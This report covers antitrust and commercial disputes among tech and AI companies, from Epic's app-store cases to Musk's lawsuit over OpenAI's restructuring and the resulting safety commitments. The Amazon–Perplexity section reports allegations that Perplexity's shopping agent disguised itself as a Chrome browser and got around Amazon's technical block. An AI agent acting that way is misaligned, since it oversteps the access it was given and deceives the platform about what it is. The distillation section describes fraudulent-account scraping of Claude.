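The U.S. Supreme Court will hear the case on January 11, 2027. In the week after Epic filed its brief, Spotify, Microsoft and the dating company Match filed a joint brief supporting Epic, and Utah, 31 other states and the District of Columbia filed another.

### Google's rules change

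In October 2024, Donato ordered Google to carry competing app stores in Google Play and give them access to its full catalog of apps. Google lost its appeal in July 2025. That November, Epic and Google asked Donato to replace the order with a settlement that would not require Google to carry the other stores. The companies had also agreed on an $800 million business partnership.

Nancy Rose, an economist at MIT, advised the court that Epic and Google's proposed settlement probably wouldn't help competing stores overcome Google Play's head start in users and apps in time. The companies withdrew it in July 2026, shortly before they were due to defend it in court.

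Epic had therefore been willing to give up the part of the order that would help other app stores most. The chip maker AMD and the cloud association CISPE could end their disputes on any terms they chose, but Epic needed a judge's permission because it already had a court order. In this way, a private antitrust suit can still benefit others after the plaintiff has agreed to settle.

Google began to carry other app stores on July 22, 2026, in the United States only. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* that Google charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews, and that developers can keep their apps out of those stores. The technology writer John Gruber expects the big developers to opt out, which could leave the other stores without popular apps and with little to offer.

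Users also had trouble finding the new stores. At a hearing in August, Epic's lawyer searched Google Play for "store for apps" and got only ordinary shops, including Walmart. Judge Donato gave Google a week to fix the search and remove extra steps before installation (Stanciuc 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). The order lasts three years, and Donato wants monthly reports (Law360, *'No Time To Waste' On Google Antitrust Reports, Judge Says*).

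Google has also lowered its fees and begun to allow other payment systems in major markets outside the United States (iClarified's *Google Opens Play Store to Alternative Payments Under Epic Settlement* (2026)), so developers there benefit from a lawsuit they didn't pay for.

### What it cost Epic

Epic asked neither company for damages, so treble damages played no part in its decision to sue. In 2025 its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, put its legal bills at more than $100 million and estimated that it had lost hundreds of millions more in iPhone sales. Fortnite was missing from Apple's US App Store for almost five years. Epic also had to pay Apple about $6 million in commissions on direct payments it had collected in 2020, and in 2024 Apple asked for another $73 million toward its legal costs.

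Few companies could afford a lawsuit on this scale. Epic earned billions from Fortnite, and Epic Games (2026) told the Supreme Court that the Chinese technology company Tencent and Disney each own more than 10 percent of its stock. Smaller developers had the same grievance, but suing would have ruined most of them. Whether Epic itself profits from the suit depends on the fee Apple may eventually charge and on how many people install Epic's store.

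Epic's suits changed what developers pay more than the government's search case has so far changed search. But Epic challenged specific rules that a judge could simply forbid, while the government was trying to revive competition in a market that Google had dominated for more than a decade.

### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

Microsoft, one of the companies that complained about Google in 2011, is now under investigation itself. In 2023 the FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing, and Google responded by accusing Microsoft of using its software licenses to lock customers into Azure. Google made the same accusation in Brussels the following year. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation into Microsoft's cloud, software licensing, security and AI businesses, after its lawyers interviewed Microsoft's competitors and business partners.

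The investigation continued after the change of government in January 2025. In early 2026 Bloomberg reported that the FTC had sent formal demands for information to companies that compete with Microsoft. Competitors have to answer these demands, so it is harder for Microsoft to portray them as the instigators. The demands also mean that the FTC does not depend on Google, which has withdrawn its European complaint.

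The FTC has announced neither charges nor an end to the investigation. In October 2026, *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a survey in which American technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid extra fees and called for regulators to step in. The survey suggests that some customers share Google's complaint, but it doesn't show that the fees are illegal.

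## How do AI companies use the law against one another?

AI companies began filing lawsuits and regulatory complaints against each other in earnest in 2025. They have fought over engineers who change jobs, placement on the iPhone and in WhatsApp, and whether competitors may train on their models' answers. Only one of the big lawsuits has reached a verdict. In May 2026 a jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

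### Trade secrets: xAI against OpenAI

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed its trade-secret suit on September 24, 2025. It claimed that employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for OpenAI. Under the federal trade-secrets statute, a company is liable if it acquires a secret that it knows or should know someone obtained improperly, or if it uses or discloses one. xAI therefore had to connect OpenAI itself to whatever its former employees took.

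Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI." xAI had shown that eight people moved to OpenAI at about the same time, which also happens when a company is a more attractive employer.

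Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve the complaint, and xAI asked for six months to investigate. She refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

The second complaint focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. OpenAI's alleged motive was that it lagged in the training techniques Li knew about and wanted Grok 4's secrets because its own next model could not compete on complex reasoning. Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that xAI also had not shown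 that the presentation contained trade secrets.

Interviewers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. If such questions were enough for a lawsuit, Judge Lin wrote, employers could be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work," as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. On June 15 she dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI for good. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired any xAI secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

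Even with a better complaint, xAI would have had difficulty proving that OpenAI used a stolen secret. Beck Reed Riden, a law firm that specializes in trade secret disputes, raises this problem in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A training method leaves few recognizable traces in the finished model, so xAI would have needed OpenAI's internal training records. OpenAI could also have answered that its researchers had the same idea independently, which is legal.

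xAI stood to gain damages and perhaps a court order against using its methods. It may also have hoped to keep its staff, whom OpenAI's lawyers described as leaving in large numbers. An engineer who has watched a colleague get sued might think twice about joining a competitor, and a recruiter might avoid xAI's people altogether. That benefit doesn't depend on winning, and the suit against Li could still provide it. But the courts limited the burden on OpenAI. The case ended in less than nine months, before OpenAI had to go through full discovery.

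### Antitrust: X and xAI against Apple and OpenAI

The Texas antitrust case got much further. It concerns a deal Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. X Corp and xAI (now SpaceXAI) argue that the deal made ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the phone and shut out competitors like Grok. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs put Apple's share of American smartphones at 65 percent and OpenAI's share of chatbots at 80 percent or more, and relied on the 2001 decision against Microsoft. They also accused Apple of pushing Grok down in its App Store rankings and delaying its updates.

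Their theory resembles the government's case over search. A chatbot's maker learns from what people ask it, so whoever gets the iPhone's users can improve faster. iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed* reports the claim that the deal kept competitors from billions of user prompts. Apple and OpenAI answered that the agreement was never exclusive and didn't stop Apple from adding other models. That is a serious objection, and Apple has since partnered with Google. But the court in the 2001 case condemned contracts that left Netscape some ways to reach users, so a deal can be illegal even if it doesn't shut rivals out completely.

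A place for Grok on the iPhone could be worth more to X and xAI than the damages they sought, because Apple chooses what hundreds of millions of people see first.

X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth and defended the choice by pointing to the court's speed. Judge Mark Pittman told all three sides to move their headquarters there if they liked litigating in the city so much, according to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, but he kept the case. In November 2025 he refused to dismiss it, in a brief order that took no position on the merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* (2025).

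That opened the way to discovery. In less than five months the case had more than 135 docket entries. These were the main fights:

| Who asked | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X and xAI | OpenAI's source code | Refused, January 2026 |
| X and xAI | Documents from Kakao, a Korean app company | South Korea refused, January 2026 |
| X and xAI | The files of Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi | Granted, May 2026 |
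| X and xAI | The files of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook | Refused, May 2026 |
| X and xAI | Documents on Apple's partnership with Google | Granted only for possible exclusivity terms, May 2026 |
| OpenAI | Musk's emails at Tesla and SpaceX | Granted, and upheld in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | The plaintiffs' settlement with Apple | Refused, September 2026 |

The request for source code shows how a company can use a lawsuit to try to examine a competitor's technology. X and xAI said they needed the code to rebut any claim that adding Grok to the iPhone was technically impossible, but they still wanted it after OpenAI offered to give up that argument. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray found in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) that the code was irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok, though he agreed it would be "of great interest" to the plaintiffs.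 He added that they had not first tried to get the information in less intrusive ways.

X and xAI also asked for the files of Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future, more capable AI. Leike resigned in May 2024, a month before Apple and OpenAI announced their deal, so his connection to the deal isn't obvious. His files might have been useful in the lawsuit Musk was then pursuing in California, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. In December 2025 the parties had agreed to let the Texas judge settle disputes over using documents from one case in the other.

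In a February 2026 court filing, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI, a plaintiff in the case, of systematically destroying evidence. OpenAI's main witness was xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He swore that senior staff discussed business almost entirely on Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and later on X's own messaging service. He said Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, and that he could not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents for the lawsuits already under way.

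The witness now works for OpenAI, so his account needs some caution. But OpenAI also cited a Delaware judge who concluded in 2022 that people around Musk had probably let Signal messages delete themselves during his dispute with Twitter. According to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026), OpenAI told the court that by late May 2026 the plaintiffs had handed over ten emails written by Musk and none of his Signal messages. X replied that Musk was not a plaintiff and that OpenAI should ask Tesla and SpaceX directly. Mealey's *Federal Judge Says X Corp. Must Turn Over Tesla, SpaceX Emails* (2026) reports that Pittman rejected this because there was reason to think Musk ran X and xAI business through his accounts at those companies.

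On September 14, 2026, X and SpaceXAI dropped their claims against Apple "with prejudice", meaning that they can never file those claims again (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI argued that the settlement might undermine the claims against it. If Apple had agreed to add Grok, for example, OpenAI could say that its own contract had never prevented this. Judge Pittman first ordered the companies to show him the agreement privately, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*, and within days ruled that OpenAI could not see it.

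The trial was due to start in October 2026, according to MLex's *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements set for Oct 2026* (2025), but is now set for March 2027. Apple, which controls the iPhone and so had the most power to exclude anyone, is no longer a defendant, but jurors will still have to decide whether the contract was illegal.

### Access to WhatsApp, phones and shops

Other disputes are about whether a large platform must let competitors offer their AI on it. In October 2025 Meta announced that companies could no longer use WhatsApp's business tools mainly to offer a general-purpose chatbot. The ban took effect in January 2026 and left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only general-purpose chatbot in the app. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from WhatsApp, and Microsoft withdrew Copilot. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

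Small companies filed many of the complaints. The Interaction Company of California, which makes an assistant called Poke, complained to the European Commission. Luzia, a Spanish start-up, and Zapia complained in Brazil. Both operated largely inside messaging apps, so the ban threatened their whole business, whereas OpenAI could send its users to its own app. Meta answered that it had built the tools so that businesses could talk to their customers, that chatbots strained its systems, and that people could use chatbots elsewhere.

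The authorities moved unusually fast. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January 2026. The Commission opened an investigation in December and told Meta in February that it intended to impose a temporary order of its own, a measure it rarely uses. In March Meta offered to let competing chatbots back into WhatsApp in Europe for twelve months, for a fee.

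Meta's fee was reportedly about 5 to 13 cents a message, depending on the country. A company whose chatbot sends someone ten answers a day would owe Meta roughly €15 to €39 a month for that person, and most people pay nothing for a chatbot. This is a clear example of raising rivals' costs, since the fee grows with every message and Meta AI doesn't pay it. It also resembles Apple's 27 percent commission on purchases outside its store. Meta has costs to recover, but they would have to be very high to explain such a price.

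OpenAI has also approached the Commission itself. In September 2025 its representatives met EU competition officials and described the difficulty of competing with entrenched companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft. They urged the Commission to stop large platforms from locking in customers. OpenAI did not file a formal complaint, and the meeting cost it almost nothing. (Microsoft owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, which makes it an odd target.)

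OpenAI would gain if the Digital Markets Act forced phone makers and search engines to open up to chatbots. In January 2026 the Commission began to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services access to Android features and search data. Officials had several reasons to do this, so it is impossible to say how much OpenAI's visit mattered. The Commission has been less willing to extend the act. Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims*, points out that the law already covers virtual assistants but the Commission has never designated one. In its April 2026 review, the Commission also saw no need to add AI as a new category. An assistant like Siri therefore escapes the rules that could have given Grok in Europe what xAI was suing for in Texas.

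**Amazon and Perplexity.** In the third access dispute, the platform, Amazon, sued Perplexity in San Francisco in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking. The suit concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet, which includes an AI agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account, find a product and buy it. Amazon said that it had repeatedly told Perplexity to stop, that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity got around a technical block within a day.

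Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of bullying. Its argument about agents was difficult to make because in 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states had ruled for Facebook against Power Ventures, a start-up that kept logging in to Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity had permission from Amazon's customers but not from Amazon. The appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

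Amazon's security concerns are reasonable, because an agent that misreads a page could buy the wrong thing or leak account details. But Amazon also earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, mostly by showing products to people as they shop, and it sells through its own AI assistant. A customer who sends an agent never sees the ads. If agents identified themselves openly, that would address much of the security concern but none of the advertising loss, so what Amazon offers agents that do so will be better evidence of its motives than the lawsuit.

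### Distillation: appealing to Washington

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models. In February 2026 both accused Chinese companies of breaking this rule, but neither sued. OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China, and Anthropic published its accusations and called on policymakers and the industry to respond.

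**The evidence.** OpenAI told the committee that accounts linked to employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had found ways around its access restrictions, including by routing requests through other companies. Anthropic gave more detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three developers:

- **MiniMax:** more than 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.
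- **Moonshot AI:** more than 3.4 million.
- **DeepSeek:** more than 150,000, some of which asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step.

Anthropic said it identified the companies from IP addresses, account data and information from other firms. Outsiders cannot check those records. If accurate, they are good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude. DeepSeek's share, about 1 percent of the total, probably explains little of its success.

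Both companies say that a model copied through distillation may lose the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer then publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can put the safeguards back. The argument is strongest when distillation gives a developer abilities it would otherwise lack. If the developer could reach the same level by itself a few months later, stopping distillation only delays it by those months, and the later model could have equally weak safeguards.

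OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest here. Chinese developers charge much less than American ones. If they had to produce all their own training material, their costs would rise, and some customers would return to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back the same competitors. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the two companies would have reason to make it even if it were.

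The three developers did not answer reporters' questions when Anthropic published its figures. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, when the journal *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, but that its data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. That statement concerned older models and did not address the accounts Anthropic described. When the White House made similar accusations in April 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington called them unjustified suppression of Chinese companies. Other critics pointed out that American developers had trained on other people's work without asking. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

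A lawsuit would have been a poor option here. American copyright law protects only works by human authors, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, and a judgment for breach of contract would be hard to enforce in China. Discovery would also have let the defendants ask how OpenAI and Anthropic gathered their own training data. An appeal to lawmakers avoids these problems, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects it.

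### Where the disputes stand

| Claim | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI took xAI's trade secrets | Federal court, San Francisco | Dismissed for good, June 2026 |
| Apple and OpenAI shut Grok out of the iPhone | Federal court, Fort Worth | Apple settled, September 2026. OpenAI awaits trial |
| Meta shut competing chatbots out of WhatsApp | Authorities in Italy, Brazil and the EU | Temporary orders in Italy and Brazil. Meta offered paid access in Europe, March 2026 |
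| Large platforms lock in customers | European Commission, informally | No formal case |
| Perplexity's agent enters Amazon without permission | Federal court, San Francisco | Injunction granted and then put on hold, March 2026 |
| Chinese developers copied American models | Congress and public opinion | No lawsuit. The White House took up the accusation, April 2026 |

Six disputes are too few to estimate how often AI companies' claims have merit, and these six all reached the news. The list would miss an unpublicized letter to a regulator, or a private threat that made a start-up drop a feature. Musk's companies brought two of the six, so some of the pattern may reflect how he does business. No one has yet had to prove an antitrust violation or a theft at trial in any of the six.

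The cases are better evidence of how quickly a complaint can produce an order. The companies that complained about WhatsApp got a first order within about three months of Meta's announcement, whereas complainants in Brussels have typically waited about five years for a decision. The order came that quickly because the authorities were willing to act before deciding who was right. Acting early helps a start-up that would otherwise run out of money, but it would help a company with a weak complaint just as much.

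## What did the legal fight over OpenAI's restructuring do for AI safety?

Musk's suit over OpenAI's restructuring was more closely related to AI safety than the disputes over engineers, iPhones and WhatsApp, which had little to do with it. OpenAI had begun as a charity for developing AI safely, and Musk, who owned a competitor, asked a court to stop it from becoming an ordinary business.

### From charity to company

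Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could complain of lost profits if it held back a product that seemed dangerous. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, according to AP.

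By 2017 the founders knew they would need billions of dollars for computing power, far more than donors were likely to give. They discussed adding a for-profit company but disagreed over who would run it. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk demanded control, stopped paying when they refused, and tried to fold OpenAI into Tesla. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that he left because his co-founders had decided on a for-profit and would not give him a fair share. He resigned from the board in February 2018.

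OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first investors), and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft became the largest investor.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would get shares and spend money on health care, education and science, but would no longer control the company. Safety advocates objected mainly to this loss of control. If a future model looked both dangerous and profitable, the nonprofit's directors were the people with a duty to put the public first and the power to stop the release.

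Musk was an OpenAI co-founder and donor with a grievance. He had also founded xAI in March 2023, so he would profit if OpenAI struggled to raise money.

### What Musk asked for

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case in June and sued again in federal court that August. By November he had added xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant, and the complaint had grown to 26 claims.

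The most important claim was breach of charitable trust. State attorneys general are mostly responsible for holding charities to their purposes, but a donor who gives money on binding terms for a particular purpose may have created a trust that a court will enforce. Musk had no written contract. His lawyer said the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust," and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had also tried Epic's suit against Apple, replied that this was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake" (Fortune, 2025).

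Musk and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendants from:

- discouraging investors from funding competitors such as xAI
- sharing directors or sensitive information between OpenAI and Microsoft
- converting OpenAI to a for-profit or transferring its important assets
- having OpenAI do business with companies in which a defendant had a financial interest.

The first of these would have helped xAI directly. None of them concerned how OpenAI tests its models or decides when to release them.

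Gonzalez Rogers refused to grant a preliminary injunction in March 2025, for reasons she gave in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). xAI had submitted three newspaper articles to prove that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors, and it admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor to confirm this. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned certain investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made active investments in competitors. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, so it was hard to argue that it was short of money.

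The judge viewed the charity claim differently. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up," Local News Matters reported, but agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion causes "significant and irreparable harm." Although she denied Musk's motion, she offered to try that claim early and put the others on hold.

### The bid and the countersuit

In February 2025, while the judge was considering the injunction, a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI gave up the conversion, and that otherwise the charity deserved whatever an outside buyer would pay. OpenAI's board rejected the offer.

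OpenAI countersued Musk in April, accusing him of trying to harm the company through social media posts, legal claims and "a sham bid for OpenAI's assets," according to Arab News' *Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI’s harassment claims denied in court*. The judge allowed the countersuit to proceed that August. OpenAI may have been wise to include the bid, because the doctrine that protects people from liability for filing lawsuits does not clearly cover a takeover offer.

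Musk's and OpenAI's accounts of the bid both make sense. A high public offer benefited the charity by making it harder for OpenAI to give the nonprofit a small stake. It also complicated fundraising for OpenAI, a competitor, and might have given Musk control of the company. OpenAI later told the court that Musk had approached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about helping to finance the bid, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined it.

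### Who else joined in

Meta had already written on its own to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2024, asking him to stop the conversion. Meta argued that OpenAI should not be able to take what it had built as a charity and use it for private gain. It warned that other start-ups would copy the method, with investors taking tax deductions for a nonprofit and converting it once it succeeded. It also said Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined his suit, were well placed to represent the public.

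Meta makes its own AI models and had an obvious interest in slowing OpenAI's fundraising, but charities were making much the same argument as Meta's letter. Netscape had told the Justice Department about secret contracts that officials would have struggled to find. Meta's letter, by contrast, relied on OpenAI's public plans and added more political weight than evidence.

In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department also filed a statement on the antitrust questions. Two Republican commissioners added their own, and *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* described the filing as supporting Musk. The filing made little difference because the judge objected that xAI had no evidence.

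Other filings came from people and groups with no competing product. Encode, a youth-led nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, filed a brief supporting the injunction in December 2024. Microsoft filed an opposition to it, according to Law360. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees told the court that the nonprofit's control was central to the mission they had signed up for. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also filed a brief. She took no side on Musk's claims and said she was reviewing the restructuring herself.

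Bonta, who was already examining OpenAI's restructuring, refused to join Musk's lawsuit. His office told Musk's lawyers in April 2025 that it did not see how the suit served the public interest.

### A verdict about the calendar

OpenAI (2025) sought summary judgment to end the case before trial, arguing that Musk had no standing to enforce a charitable trust, that no such trust existed, and that one of his fraud claims came too late. Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to a jury in January 2026.

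The judge split the trial in two, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) explains. In the first part, a jury would advise her on whether OpenAI was liable. In the second, she would decide on remedies herself. Musk wanted any damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

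The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk told jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity." His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and begun selling the Picassos. Musk accepted that OpenAI could have a for-profit arm, but said it should never have overshadowed the nonprofit. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no conditions, that he had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI under his own control, and that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

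The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. The limit for breach of charitable trust is three years, and he filed in August 2024, so his claim was on time only if he neither knew nor had reason to know of the breach before August 2021. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 ended the limits on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had created the for-profit arm in 2019. Microsoft's lawyers relied on a 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

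On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI and Microsoft.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing, but both sides claimed more from the verdict. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk was holding his claims back "to use them as a weapon" against a competitor. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said that nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). But the timing defense was more than a technicality, because it drew on the same evidence as the main dispute. Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, said in The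 American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that her side used Musk's early knowledge that OpenAI would need billions to show both that he sued too late and that nobody had deceived him.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. Because other claims were still open, he first asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, which OpenAI opposed. His chances look poor. The judge said there was "substantial" evidence for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, and appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances.

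The rest of the case continues. In July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust and other remaining claims (MLex, *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026). Swift and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, reported that Musk had also won an order that could get the antitrust claims heard after all, but they doubt the claims will get far. OpenAI's countersuit was unresolved after the verdict.

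### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI had finished restructuring six months before the trial. In May 2025 it dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. It completed a revised plan on October 28, after Jennings had issued a statement of no objection and Bonta had signed an agreement with the company. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it. Investors then valued OpenAI at $500 billion, which made the foundation's stake worth about $130 billion.

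The main conditions that bear on safety are:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
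- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
- The company must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to how it is governed.

The second condition is unusual. Directors of an ordinary company who delay a profitable product can expect shareholders to object, and directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. The attorneys general removed that requirement for safety decisions.

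The other conditions achieve less in practice. OpenAI had set up the safety committee in 2024 and had already said that the committee could delay a release, so the attorneys general mostly turned a voluntary policy into a commitment to two states. When the deal closed, the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so the directors would largely be supervising themselves and were unlikely to be strict. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors did not also sit on the company's board. The advocacy group Public Citizen, which had wanted the attorneys general to go much further, argued that the foundation would in effect serve the company.

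The nonprofit also lost its claim on all profits above the investors' caps, which could have been enormous if OpenAI built AGI. It now owns a fixed share, plus a right to more stock if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

### How much of this did the suit cause?

The order of events makes it hard to give Musk most of the credit:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Public Citizen asks Bonta to examine whether OpenAI still deserves to be a nonprofit |
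| February 2024 | Musk files his first suit |
| September 2024 | News outlets report that OpenAI plans to end the nonprofit's control |
| October 2024 | Jennings's office tells OpenAI that it will have to review any restructuring |
| December 2024 | Meta writes to Bonta. Encode and Jennings file their briefs |
| March 2025 | Gonzalez Rogers refuses the injunction but offers an early trial |
| April 2025 | Former employees, academics and charities urge the attorneys general to stop the plan |
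| May 2025 | OpenAI agrees that the nonprofit will stay in control |
| September 2025 | Bonta and Jennings warn OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbot use |
| October 2025 | Both attorneys general accept the revised restructuring |

Bonta and Jennings had power over OpenAI regardless of Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and most of its assets in California, and either attorney general could have gone to court to protect its charitable assets. Standing was the weak point in Musk's case from the start, but nobody could have argued that the attorneys general lacked it. Public Citizen had raised concerns about the charitable assets before Musk sued. By April 2025, a coalition of dozens of California charities, including the San Francisco Foundation, was pressing Bonta to act, and former OpenAI employees and prominent AI researchers had signed an open letter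 asking both officials to block the conversion. Less than two weeks after that letter, OpenAI reversed its plan and credited its talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general, though it had no reason to credit Musk.

The best argument for the suit's influence is the March 2025 ruling. Gonzalez Rogers strongly implied that a plaintiff with clear standing might have won an injunction, and the two attorneys general had that standing. This must have strengthened their position in the negotiations that followed. OpenAI also faced a deadline, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could halve a $40 billion funding round if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025. A trial that fall could have made OpenAI miss it. But in early April the judge set the trial for March 2026, which removed most of the time pressure before OpenAI changed its plan.

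OpenAI later waited for both attorneys general to agree before it restructured, but it did not wait for Musk's trial. It apparently believed that their objection could stop the deal and that his suit was an acceptable risk.

Musk had even less influence on the safety conditions themselves. He wanted the conversion stopped and Altman removed, and did not ask for a stronger safety committee or for directors to ignore profit in safety decisions. The conditions may instead have come from concern about recent deaths. In September 2025, after the suicide of a California teenager who had confided in ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI that its safeguards had failed, and mentioned their review of the restructuring in the same letter.

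The suit probably helped a little to keep the nonprofit in control and had little effect on the rest of the restructuring. Only the people in the negotiations know how often OpenAI's lawyers worried about the trial.

### What the case revealed about safety

The legal fight brought out documents that the public would otherwise not have seen. When Musk first sued, OpenAI published old emails to defend itself. In a 2016 email, Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the technology got closer to working, and Musk agreed. Musk's lawyers then filed emails from 2017 in which Sutskever worried that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI and asked why Altman wanted so badly to be chief executive. These emails show that the founders argued early on about concentrated power, one of the main concerns in AI safety.

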